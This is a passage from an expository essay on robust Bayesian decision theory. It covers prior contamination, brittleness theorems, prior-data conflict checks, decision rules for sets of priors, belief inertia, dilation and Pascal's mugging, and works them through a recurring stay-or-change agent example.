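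Berger and Berliner also study choosing the prior in the class that makes the observed data most probable. Here that prior puts all the contamination on the ordinary hypothesis, and the agent changes. The method uses the report twice, once to choose the prior and once to update it. It also needs a report. While the agent stays and sees only what both hypotheses predict, every prior in the class makes the data equally probable, so the method cannot choose among them.

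### When utility has no limit

A contamination class can also undo fixes for Pascal's mugging. Suppose the agent's base prior includes a leverage penalty, so that the mugger gains nothing by naming more victims. The agent then allows for a one-in-a-trillion error in that prior, with no restriction on the contaminating distribution q. One prior in the class assigns that entire trillionth to the mugger's story. Under that prior, paying saves a trillionth of N lives in expectation, where N is the number of victims the mugger names, so he can again make paying look better by naming more.

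Another prior in the class puts the same share on the hypothesis that paying kills N people. If N has no limit, the difference in expected utility between paying and refusing ranges from minus infinity to plus infinity. This is true for any ε above zero, however small. The same problem arises without a mugger. For any N, the class also includes priors that put that share on crossing the road saving or killing N people, so under this analysis every decision depends on the prior.

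This is worse than the original mugging in one way, because the length of the mugger's story no longer limits its probability. In the original, that probability came from the agent's prior, and a complexity prior at least gives longer stories lower probabilities. An unrestricted contamination can put all its mass on the story, giving it a probability of at least ε however long it is.

The agent can keep the range finite by applying the leverage penalty to every contamination or by bounding utility. Either restriction handles the mugger case. But the stay-or-change example already has bounded utilities, and its class of priors is still built around 0.7.

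### Bayesian brittleness

So far the agent has varied the weights of its hypotheses while keeping their predictions fixed. Owhadi and colleagues found that when the predictions can also vary slightly, the conclusion can be almost anything, which they call brittleness.

In one of their examples, a statistician wants to estimate the average of an unknown distribution of numbers between 0 and 1, and has seen a single number, 0.5, recorded to a certain precision. Her model has one parameter, θ, which she thinks is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The distribution is concentrated near 0 when θ is near 0, and near 1 when θ is near 1. The model is symmetrical, so after seeing 0.5 she estimates the average at 0.5.

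A second statistician uses the same model with one change. For every θ below 0.999, he divides the probability of a very narrow interval around 0.5 by a billion and spreads the probability he removed over the rest of the range. By making the interval narrow enough, he can bring each of his distributions as close to hers as he likes in total variation distance. Like her, he expects an average of about 0.5 before seeing the data.

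The observation is then 0.5, recorded precisely enough to fall inside the interval. Values of θ above 0.999 had a prior probability of only 1 in 1,000, and they give 0.5 a low probability because they put nearly all of it close to 1. But all the other values now give 0.5 a billionth of the probability they did before. The high values therefore end up more than a thousand times as probable as the rest put together, and his estimate of the average is close to 1. A third statistician could use the same trick to get an estimate close to 0.

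The first of two theorems generalizes this example to almost any standard model with continuous data. If each of the model's distributions can shift by some total variation distance, however small, and the data are precise enough, the resulting estimates cover the whole range of values that the model allowed before the data. Collecting more data doesn't help, because the required precision doesn't depend on the number of observations.

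The second theorem concerns partly specified priors. In *Brittleness of Bayesian Inference Under Finite Information in a Continuous World*, Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan (2018) again consider estimating the average of a distribution between 0 and 1. Suppose the statistician states her beliefs about the average of the numbers, the average of their squares, the average of their cubes, and so on up to some finite power, and leaves everything else open. If the data are precise enough, the priors that fit her beliefs give estimates ranging from 0 to 1. Including more powers doesn't prevent this, although the data may then have to be more precise.

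Neither theorem applies to the stay-or-change example, which has two hypotheses and a few possible outcomes. Owhadi and colleagues accept that Bayesian conclusions are robust when the number of possible outcomes is finite. Brittleness also disappears at a fixed precision if the statistician specifies enough powers.

### Replies to the brittleness theorems

An obvious objection is that the second statistician cheated, because nobody could put the gap exactly where the data would fall without seeing them first. Owhadi and Scovel (2015), in a blog post also called *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference*, agree that this causes the brittleness. The analysis looks for the worst prior after the data are in, and the data may have been extremely improbable under that prior. They reply that robust Bayesian analysis always works this way. An analysis that uses the contamination class does the same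 when it moves q to whichever hypothesis best fits the evidence.

That is a fair answer to a critic who accepts robust analysis in general, but it doesn't make the worst priors credible. Someone who would never have proposed the gap in advance has little reason to worry that her model contains one. The theorems are more troubling for someone who says that any model close to hers is acceptable, because a model can be close to hers in total variation distance and still contain the gap.

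Owhadi and colleagues also reply that the trouble doesn't come only from strange-looking models. They limit how much the hypotheses may disagree about the data by requiring each to give the data a probability between 1/α and α times a baseline. In their example, the quantity of interest has an upper limit of 0.5 before the data are seen. The most extreme prior gives the data α times the baseline probability when the quantity is high and 1/α times when it is low. This multiplies the odds by α², so the limit rises to 0.8 for α = 2 and to 0.99 for α = 10.

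If α is 1, every hypothesis predicts the data equally well, so the statistician learns nothing from the data and the conclusion stays as robust as it was before. If each observation has its own tolerance, the disagreement compounds. With a tolerance of 10% per observation, 24 observations are enough to raise the limit to 0.99. Owhadi and colleagues conclude that learning and robustness conflict. The staying agent is an example of the α = 1 case, since its weight of 0.7 is stable only because nothing the agent sees is relevant to that weight.

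Other mathematicians have proved that Bayesian conclusions are stable, which seems to contradict the argument so far. *On the Local Lipschitz Stability of Bayesian Inverse Problems* (Sprungk, 2020) shows that if two priors are a total variation distance d apart, their posteriors after the same data are at most 2d/Z apart. Z is the average probability of the data under the hypotheses, weighted by one of the priors and scaled so that the best-fitting hypothesis has a value of 1.

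Sprungk explains that the two sets of results measure closeness differently. In the brittleness theorem, two models are close if, for each hypothesis, their predictions nearly agree over all the data that might have appeared. Their predictions can still differ greatly for the data that did appear, if those data were improbable enough. Sprungk holds the observed data fixed and compares the two models' predictions for them, averaged over the hypotheses. By that measure the two statisticians are far apart, since they disagree by a factor of a billion about the number 0.5 for nearly every θ. The priors in the second theorem needn't be close to each other either, since they have to agree only on a finite list of features.

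The stability result also weakens as data accumulate, because the data usually single out a small group of hypotheses, so Z shrinks and the limit of 2d/Z grows. If Z is one in a million, the limit is uninformative unless the priors are less than one in two million apart. Sprungk shows that beliefs really can be this sensitive to the prior. When the possible hypotheses form a continuum, a slight change to the prior can remove all the weight from a tiny region around the truth. An agent with the altered prior will then settle on some other hypothesis, and its beliefs will end up almost entirely different from those of an agent with the original prior.

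In the stay-or-change example, Z is 1 because both hypotheses perfectly predict the results of staying. The two priors start 0.699 apart, and updating does not change that distance. Stability in Sprungk's sense means that a small error in the prior remains fairly small, but it does not help when the initial error is large.

### When the data conflict with the prior

An agent can check whether the data look surprising under its own prior instead of comparing many priors. Al-Labadi and Evans describe a check of this kind that Michael Evans and Hadas Moshonov developed in 2006. The statistician first checks the model, meaning the predictions that go with each hypothesis, because testing the prior makes little sense if every hypothesis is wrong. She then takes a summary of the data that keeps all the information about the hypotheses, and calculates the probability, under the prior, of a summary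 at least as improbable as the one she got. A very small probability means that the data favour hypotheses that the prior gave little weight.

In one of Al-Labadi and Evans's examples, the prior for an unknown average is a bell curve centred on 0.5 with a standard deviation of 1. Each sample has 20 observations, whose standard deviation is also 1. In another example, the prior for an unknown success rate is centred on 0.2, and each sample has 20 trials.

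| Example | Observed result | Result of the check | How much better another prior could predict the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown average | 0.26 | 0.81 | 4.7 times |
| Unknown average | 4.09 | 0.0005 | 2,097 times |
| Success rate | 3 successes in 20 | 0.71 | 1.4 times |
| Success rate | 17 successes in 20 | 0.000006 | 46,396 times |

The last column connects the check to robustness. When the data conflict with the prior, some other prior predicts them far better, and even a small contamination by that prior gains a great deal of weight. If it predicts the data r times as well as the base prior, its share of the agent's belief grows from ε to

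εr / (1 − ε + εr).

With ε at 0.01, an r of 4.7 raises the share to about 4.5%. An r of 2,097 raises it to about 95%, so a 1% doubt about the prior determines the conclusion. Pericchi likewise observes that neighbourhood classes in general become less precise when the data and the prior disagree.

This makes the check useful when an ordinary statistical prior turns out to be badly placed. The statistician can use it to see that her conclusion is fragile without first choosing a class.

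### Data that every hypothesis predicts

The check detects no problem in the stay-or-change example. Both hypotheses predict 0.3 in every period of staying, and the agent observes exactly that, so the check returns 1, the highest possible result, whether the bad hypothesis has a weight of 0.001, 0.7 or 0.999999. No other prior could have predicted the data better, so r is 1 and a contamination never grows beyond its original share. By Al-Labadi and Evans's standard, the agent's prior does not conflict with its data, and small errors in the prior are no cause for concern.

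The dogmatic prior passes for the same reason. Its punishing world makes the same predictions as the ordinary mixture while the agent follows the policy. If those predictions are poor, the check may show a conflict, but it would show the same conflict without the punishing world. Christiano's simulators would also pass, since they predict everything correctly until they intervene.

Even a successful change wouldn't necessarily trigger the check. With a weight of 0.7 on the bad hypothesis, the agent gives success a probability of 0.3, which is too high to count as a conflict. A success would still rule out the bad hypothesis, so the agent would correct its belief without learning that its prior had been unreasonable. With a weight of 0.999, the probability of success is 0.001 and a success would trigger the check, but only after the agent had made the change it should have avoided according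 to its prior.

Al-Labadi and Evans use a more informative quantity, the relative belief ratio, which is the probability of a hypothesis after the data divided by its probability before. A ratio above 1 means that the data support the hypothesis, and a ratio below 1 means that they count against it. For the staying agent, the ratio is 1 for both hypotheses after any number of periods, so the bad hypothesis's weight of 0.7 comes entirely from the prior.

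That gives the agent a reason to look for other priors it could equally well have started from, including ones far from its own. At the extreme, it could admit every prior over the two hypotheses. The bad hypothesis's weight then ranges from 0 to 1, and the range never narrows, however long the agent watches itself stay. Pericchi calls such a result vacuous and notes that the class of all priors seldom leads to a useful conclusion. Here the agent still has to decide whether to change, but the result at least correctly shows that the decision depends entirely on the prior, which the class around 0.7 with an ε of 0.1 did not show.

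## Choosing with a set of priors

When a robust analysis shows that a decision depends on the prior, the agent still has to choose. It can keep all the priors it considers reasonable and use a rule that takes every one of them into account. Five well-known rules do this, and they give different answers in the stay-or-change example. Under some of them, the skewed prior no longer determines the choice, but only if the set also contains a better prior.

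### Belief as a committee

The philosopher Isaac Levi and the statistician Peter Walley, who wrote *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991), argued that scant evidence often doesn't justify any single probability, so they represented belief by a set of probability distributions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares the set to a committee. Each member has an ordinary prior and updates it by Bayes' rule, and the agent holds a view only if all the members share it.

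A set of priors can show a difference that a single probability hides. If you know a coin is fair, your probability of heads is 0.5. If you know nothing about the coin, you may also choose 0.5 by symmetry, but a range from 0 to 1 shows that you have no evidence for that figure. In *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Decision Making*, Hill (2018) describes a doctor who thinks that each of two patients has a two-thirds chance of a disease that calls for invasive treatment. One patient's tests all point the same way, while the other's conflict. Under expected utility theory, the doctor should give both the same treatment, but Hill thinks the doctor could reasonably be more cautious with the second.

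Suppose the agent in the stay-or-change example can't choose between the reference prior and the skewed one, so it considers every prior that gives the bad hypothesis a weight from 0.001 to 0.7. Staying is worth 0.3 under all these priors. Changing is worth 0.7992 when the weight is 0.001 and 0.24 when it is 0.7.

### Five rules

Maximin picks the option whose lowest expected utility across the priors is highest. The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave axioms for it in 1989. Leonid Hurwicz's rule picks the option with the highest weighted average of its lowest and highest expected utilities. The lowest gets a weight of α, which measures the agent's pessimism, and the highest gets 1 − α.

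E-admissibility, which Levi favoured, permits any option that is best under at least one prior in the set. Maximality, which Walley favoured, excludes an option only if a single alternative is better under every prior.

An option's regret under a given prior is how far its expected utility falls short of the best option's. Minimax regret picks the option whose largest regret across the set of priors is smallest.

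| Rule | Staying | Changing | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | Lowest value 0.3 | Lowest value 0.24 | Stay |
| E-admissibility | Best if the weight is above 0.625 | Best if the weight is below 0.625 | Either |
| Maximality | Not worse on every prior | Not worse on every prior | Either |
| Hurwicz | 0.3 | 0.24α + 0.7992(1 − α) | Change, unless α is above about 0.893 |
| Minimax regret | Greatest regret 0.4992 | Greatest regret 0.06 | Change |

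### Why the verdicts differ

*Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) describes maximin as the best an agent can do if nature picks the distribution that will hurt the agent most. Nothing in the stay-or-change example suggests that nature is hostile. *Second order beliefs models* (2014) points out that acting on the worst prior is very pessimistic if the set contains every prior the information allows, but much less so if the agent has already narrowed the set.

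A single skewed prior can determine what a maximin agent chooses. As long as the set includes the weight of 0.7, the lowest value of changing is 0.24, and adding a hundred priors close to the reference prior makes no difference. Maximin does protect against the opposite mistake. If the bad hypothesis deserved a weight of 0.9 and the agent's own prior gave it only 0.1, an agent whose set included both would stay, as it should.

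E-admissibility and maximality may not settle which option to choose. They permit the same options when there are only two to choose from, but can differ when there are more. In an example from Troffaes, the probability that a coin lands heads is between 0.28 and 0.7. One bet pays 4 on heads and nothing on tails, another pays 4 on tails and nothing on heads, a third pays 3 on heads and 2 on tails, and a fourth pays 2.35 either way. Whatever the probability of heads, at least one of the first three bets has an expected value of 2.4 or more, so the fourth is never best and E-admissibility excludes it. Maximality permits it because no other bet is better at every probability in the range. Maximin chooses it because its lowest expected value is 2.35, while no other bet's is above 2.28.

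The Hurwicz rule requires a degree of pessimism, α, which the evidence doesn't determine. In the stay-or-change example, choosing α is equivalent to choosing a single prior, because the agent acts as if the bad hypothesis had a weight of 0.7α + 0.001(1 − α). If α is 0.9, that weight is about 0.63, and the agent stays.

Minimax regret gives the right verdict here because a mistaken change does less harm than a missed one. If the possible loss under the bad hypothesis were 1 instead of 0.3, the greatest regret from changing would be 0.55, and the agent would stay. The verdict can also depend on an option the agent doesn't take. Suppose the agent could also hide, which yields 1 if the bad hypothesis is true and 0.2 if the ordinary one is. When the bad hypothesis has a weight of 0.7, hiding has an expected value of 0.76, which raises the greatest regret from changing to 0.52. The greatest regret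 from staying is still 0.4992, and the greatest regret from hiding is about 0.6, so the agent stays. It would have changed if hiding had not been an option.

### Thresholds and muggers

A set of priors makes a probability threshold harder to apply, because some priors can put a hypothesis above the threshold and others below it. Suppose the agent ignores probabilities below 10^−9, and its priors give a disaster a probability of anywhere from 10^−12 to 10^−6. If the agent ignores a disaster only when every prior puts it below the threshold, the highest probability determines whether the disaster is ignored, and the agent ignores fewer hypotheses as the set widens.

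The agent could instead ignore a hypothesis whenever any prior puts it below the threshold, but then a wide set of priors excludes too many hypotheses. If the bad hypothesis has a weight anywhere from 0.001 to 0.999 and the threshold is 0.01, some priors put the bad hypothesis below the threshold and others put the ordinary one below it. The agent would ignore both and have no hypotheses left.

A range of probabilities doesn't stop a mugger either. *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* (Hiller and Hasan, 2023) continues Bostrom's dialogue. Pascal won't name a single probability that the mugger will deliver, so the mugger lets him give a range, which runs from one in 10 quadrillion down to infinitesimally above zero. The mugger asks for a lower bound above zero, and Pascal declines because the mugger could beat any bound he named by promising more.

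He is right to decline. If he had named a lower bound of 10^−30, an offer of 10^31 happy days would be worth at least 10 days under every prior in the set. The wallet is worth one day, so all five rules would require him to pay.

The rules disagree if the range goes down to zero. With Pascal's upper limit and Bostrom's original offer of 1,000 quadrillion days, the expected net value of paying ranges from −1 to 99 days. Pascal refuses under maximin, and may do either under E-admissibility or maximality. Under minimax regret he pays, because his maximum regret is 99 days if he refuses and 1 day if he pays. Under the Hurwicz rule he pays unless α is above 0.99, and the mugger can overcome any α below 1 by raising his offer.

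A maximin agent refuses this mugger only because the mugger makes a promise rather than a threat. Yudkowsky's mugger threatens to kill people if he doesn't get the money, so refusing has the lowest expected utility, and a maximin agent pays. With a floor on utility, the threat would be too small to matter at these probabilities.

Later in the dialogue, Pascal offers a probability that falls as the promised reward grows. The mugger replies that for any number of days x he might promise, 2^x of his colleagues are silently promising the same, so the expected utility of paying no longer converges. Pascal could make his probabilities fall faster, but his only reason would be to keep his wallet, and refusing to give any probabilities would be just as ad hoc.

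Hiller and Hasan themselves answer that there may be many muggers, so refusing this one carries similar tiny chances of a vast reward. Those chances might cancel out under a single prior, but under a set of priors they cancel only if every prior treats the muggers symmetrically. An agent that doubts its priors has little reason to assume that.

### Where the set comes from

Defenders of sets of priors often begin by noting how odd an exact probability can sound. Clifton, in *You probably already like imprecise probabilities*, imagines a friend who puts the chance of rain tomorrow at 0.50496847. Most people would find this silly, and Clifton concludes that the real disagreement is over how imprecise our beliefs should be. A commenter replied that 0.5 is also an exact number, and that hardly any decision depends on the difference. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Should you go with your best guess?*,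 defends indeterminate beliefs about much larger questions, and warns that such beliefs might leave us clueless about how our decisions affect the distant future.

Clifton is probably right that few people would defend all eight digits, but a set needs endpoints, and these can be as hard to justify as a single number. Suppose the agent knows that its prior depends on an arbitrary description language. It starts from the reference prior and admits every language that makes the bad hypothesis up to ten bits shorter. Changing is then worth at least 0.395, and a maximin agent changes. If it allows eleven bits, changing might be worth only 0.26, and the agent stays. A minimax regret agent changes in both cases, so the agent could at least choose a rule less sensitive to the endpoint.

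This way of building a set has one clear advantage over a contamination class centred on 0.7. It starts from the known source of the error, so it can include priors far from the agent's own. But the agent has to know the source. If it has never questioned its language, its set may leave out the reference prior, and no rule can then take that prior into account.

### When the set is too wide to learn

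Evidence can make the rules agree if the set of priors isn't too wide. One good report from the neighbour described earlier lowers the highest weight in the set from 0.7 to about 0.61 and the lowest from 0.001 to about 0.0007. Changing is now the better choice under every prior, so all five rules select it.

If the set had started with every weight between 0 and 1, the report would have left the set unchanged, because for any weight, however high, some prior in the set would lead to it after the report. A maximin agent would stay even after a thousand good reports. Philosophers call this belief inertia.

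Narrowing the set of priors doesn't always solve the problem. In *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, Vallinder considers a coin of unknown bias. Suppose we keep only priors that put the chance of heads on the first toss between 0.1 and 0.9 and don't rule out any range of biases. Vallinder proves that after any sequence of tosses, the probabilities of heads on the next toss will still cover the whole range from 0.1 to 0.9.

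This happens because the set contains priors that change very slowly with new data. One of them is equivalent to having already observed 40,000 tosses with 35,990 heads, so its initial probability of heads is just under 0.9. After 500 heads in 1,000 real tosses, that probability is still 0.89.

Benétreau-Dupin (2014), in *The Bayesian Who Knew Too Much*, explains that statisticians therefore prefer sets that represent near-ignorance and leave out such dogmatic priors. Suppose each prior has at most the weight of two earlier tosses, but the priors differ in how many of those tosses were heads. Across the set, the probability of heads on the first toss can be almost anything. After 500 heads in 1,000 tosses, every prior gives a probability of heads between 0.499 and 0.501. An agent can thus be almost entirely uncommitted about the coin and still learn quickly, as long as it limits how much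 weight its priors can have. Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, likewise argues that inertia isn't a problem for a large class of imprecise beliefs.

Vallinder mainly argues against the view, which he attributes to James Joyce, that a rational agent's set must contain every prior compatible with the agent's evidence. Before the agent has any evidence, almost every prior is compatible, so the probability of nearly any claim about the world ranges from 0 to 1. Later evidence can narrow the range only if it settles the claim or reveals its objective chance. Learning about chances usually requires some confidence in a physical theory, and the agent's probability for that theory also ranges from 0 to 1. Joyce accepts inertia for the coin because he thinks someone who knows nothing about its bias doesn't know how to learn from the tosses either, but inertia is much harder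 to accept for nearly every belief we have.

Defenders can exclude the stubborn priors, as Benétreau-Dupin's statisticians do, but then they go beyond the evidence, as they accused users of a single prior of doing. This objection works against Joyce's strict view but not against sets in general, because an agent worried about a skewed prior only needs a set that contains some better priors, even if that set doesn't follow from the evidence alone. Moss (2020), in *Global Constraints on Imprecise Credences*, instead solves the problem by placing constraints on the set as a whole.

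An agent could also discard any prior that gave the observed data a very low probability. *Updating Confidence in Beliefs* (Hill 2019) suggests that if the evidence was surprising according to a prior, that may be a reason to disregard the prior. Vallinder points out that the result can depend on the order in which the evidence arrives, and that the agent may end up with no priors. The method also doesn't help the staying agent, because every prior in its set correctly predicts 0.3.

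### Dilation

Evidence can even make a set of priors wider, which philosophers call dilation. Roger White devised a well-known example with a fair coin. It starts with a claim you know nothing about. Someone who knows whether the claim is true paints over the coin so that you can't tell which side is heads. They then write the claim on one side and its negation on the other, putting whichever is true on the heads side. They toss the coin and show you that it landed with the claim facing up.

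The coin landed heads if the claim is true and tails if it is false, so your probability of heads should now equal your probability for the claim. Before the toss, every prior in your set gave heads a probability of 0.5. Now those probabilities range from 0 to 1, and the same would have happened if the negation had landed face up.

Dilation can make a maximin agent avoid information. Suppose the claim is the bad hypothesis, with a weight from 0.001 to 0.7, and the agent can take either 0.3 for certain or a ticket that pays 0.8 if the coin landed heads. Before the agent looks at the coin, the ticket is worth 0.4 on every prior, so the agent prefers it. If the agent sees the bad hypothesis facing up, the probability of heads may be as low as 0.001. If it sees the negation, that probability may be as low as 0.3, which makes the ticket worth as little as 0.24. The agent would take the 0.3 in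 both cases, so it would pay up to 0.1 not to look.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a partial defence of dilation. The writing on the coin is irrelevant only to someone who thinks the claim is exactly 50% likely to be true, so updating each prior in the set is sensible. The two possible results also lead to different states of belief, even though the range for heads is 0 to 1 after both, because any prior whose probability of heads rises after one result has a lower probability of heads after the other. This explains why the range widens, but the maximin agent still pays to avoid learning the result, which an agent with a single prior would never do in this situation.

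### Elga's two bets

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, argues that no acceptable rule exists for choosing with a set of priors. In his example, you know that someone is about to offer you two bets on a claim H, one right after the other. Bet A loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 if it is false. Bet B wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 if it is false. Taking both guarantees a gain of $5, so it makes no sense to refuse both.

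Nobody with a single probability for H would refuse both bets, because A is favourable whenever that probability is below 0.6, and B whenever it is above 0.4. But if your probabilities range from 0.1 to 0.8, the expected value of A is between −$5 and $12.50, and that of B is between −$7.50 and $10. E-admissibility and maximality then permit you to refuse each bet when it is offered, so you could end up with nothing.

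Elga considers several ways to avoid this. You could always bet according to the midpoint of your range, but then a ticket that pays $100 if H is true would be worth exactly $45 to you. Anyone who thinks the evidence is too vague for an exact probability should find an exact price just as suspicious. Refusing A could narrow your range so that you then accept B, but your opinion of H would have changed without any new evidence about it. You could also plan to accept B if you refuse A. Elga objects that B offers someone who cares only about money the same prospects whether or not she has refused A, so rationality can't require her to accept it in one case and not the other.

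In *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012), Elga conceded that maximin escapes the argument if the agent thinks ahead. The agent foresees that it will accept B if it accepts A, because the two together guarantee $5, and that it will otherwise refuse both and get nothing. It therefore accepts both. But thinking ahead also makes the agent willing to pay to avoid information, as in the painted coin example.

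In *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, Bradley and Steele (2014) argue that an agent with a set of priors can make reasonable sequences of decisions. They think a rule can legitimately permit the agent to refuse both bets. This does seem a real drawback, especially when the agent can see both bets coming, because refusing both leaves it $5 worse off whatever happens. But Elga's argument concerns consistency between choices and doesn't test whether the underlying probabilities are any good. An agent that gives the bad hypothesis a weight of exactly 0.7 passes Elga's test and still stays.

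### Ranking and weighting the priors

Hill's 2018 paper replaces the single set of priors with nested sets. The smallest contains the priors the agent trusts most, and each larger set adds some that the agent trusts less. If a belief holds under every prior in a large set, the agent holds it with great confidence. The agent should use a larger set when more is at stake in a decision.

Hill (2025), in *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Policy Making*, illustrates the idea with an international assessment of how much the climate would eventually warm if carbon dioxide doubled. Its best estimate is 3°C, with high confidence that the figure is likely to be between 2.5 and 4°C, but only medium confidence that it is very likely to be below 5°C. On Hill's approach, a minor decision could rely on both judgements, while a more important one might have to rely on the first alone.

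In the stay-or-change example, suppose the lowest weight is 0.001 in every set, while the highest is 0.1 in the smallest set, 0.5 in the next and 0.7 in the largest. The agent applies maximin, using a larger set when the stakes are higher. The lowest value of changing is 0.72 in the smallest set, 0.4 in the next and 0.24 in the largest, so the agent changes unless the stakes are high. But the agent has to know which priors to trust. If the smallest set contains only weights from 0.65 to 0.7, every larger set contains them too, and the agent stays whatever the stakes.

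Economists often weight the priors instead of ranking them. In the smooth ambiguity model of Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, the agent assigns a probability μ to each prior π and chooses the option with the highest value of

Σ μ(π) × φ(EU_π), where the sum runs over the priors.

The function φ represents the agent's attitude to not knowing which prior is right. If φ is a straight line, the agent acts on the average prior. If φ levels off as expected utility rises, the agent prefers options whose expected utility varies less across priors.

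With only the reference prior and the skewed prior in the set, an agent with a linear φ stays if it gives the skewed prior a probability above about 0.893. If φ is a square root, the threshold is about 0.857. An agent that gives the two priors even odds therefore changes in either case. This improves on maximin because the skewed prior's influence now depends on the probability the agent gives it.

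But the probabilities over priors can be skewed too. An agent that is 95% sure of its skewed prior stays, and watching itself stay won't reduce that confidence. Separately, Epstein (2010) uses two thought experiments in *A Paradox for the "Smooth Ambiguity" Model of Preference* to question whether the model separates what the agent believes from its attitude to uncertainty. Defenders of the model reply that it handles both experiments naturally.

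### Learning with sets of priors

In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, Appel and Kosoy (2025) study agents that learn by acting when no exact model of the world is available. Each of an agent's models assigns every action a set of possible distributions over outcomes. In every round, nature can pick any distribution from the set for the chosen action, and can base its pick on what has happened so far. One of their examples is a household robot that can predict fairly well how objects will move but can only place limits on what people will do.

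The benchmark for the agent's total reward is what the best action would earn if every round's outcome came from the worst distribution a true model allows. In the two settings analysed in detail, the shortfall over T rounds grows roughly as √T, so the average shortfall per round shrinks toward zero. If several models are true, this result holds for the one that guarantees the highest reward.

The agent forecasts outcomes with a kind of prediction market, in which each model is a bettor that gains wealth when it disagrees with the market and turns out to be right. An extra, pessimistic bettor profits whenever the market's reward forecast is too high. The agent chooses actions that either have low regret or help it tell its models apart, so it explores on purpose. The method isn't computationally efficient, and Appel and Kosoy leave open whether a fast algorithm could match its results in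 one of the two settings.

In the stay-or-change example, the value of the guarantee depends on how the agent represents its uncertainty. Suppose the agent has two separate models, one in which changing always yields 0.8 and another in which it always yields 0. If the first model is true, the guarantee compares what the agent gets with 0.8 per round, so an agent that always stays falls short by 0.5 every round. The agent has to try changing to meet the guarantee.

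Now suppose the agent has a single model that allows changing to yield anything from 0.24 to 0.7992 on average, with nature free to choose. The most any action guarantees is 0.3, and an agent that stays forever has no regret, even if changing would bring 0.7992 every time. An agent that wants to overcome a skewed prior by learning should therefore keep the bad hypothesis as a separate model rather than merging it with the others into a single range.

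The guarantee is also weak when a mistake can be permanent. If one change could reduce every later reward to 0, even for staying, then a true model must include 0 as a possible reward for staying. If no other true model guarantees a higher reward, the guaranteed reward is 0, and an agent that ruins itself in the first round still meets the standard.
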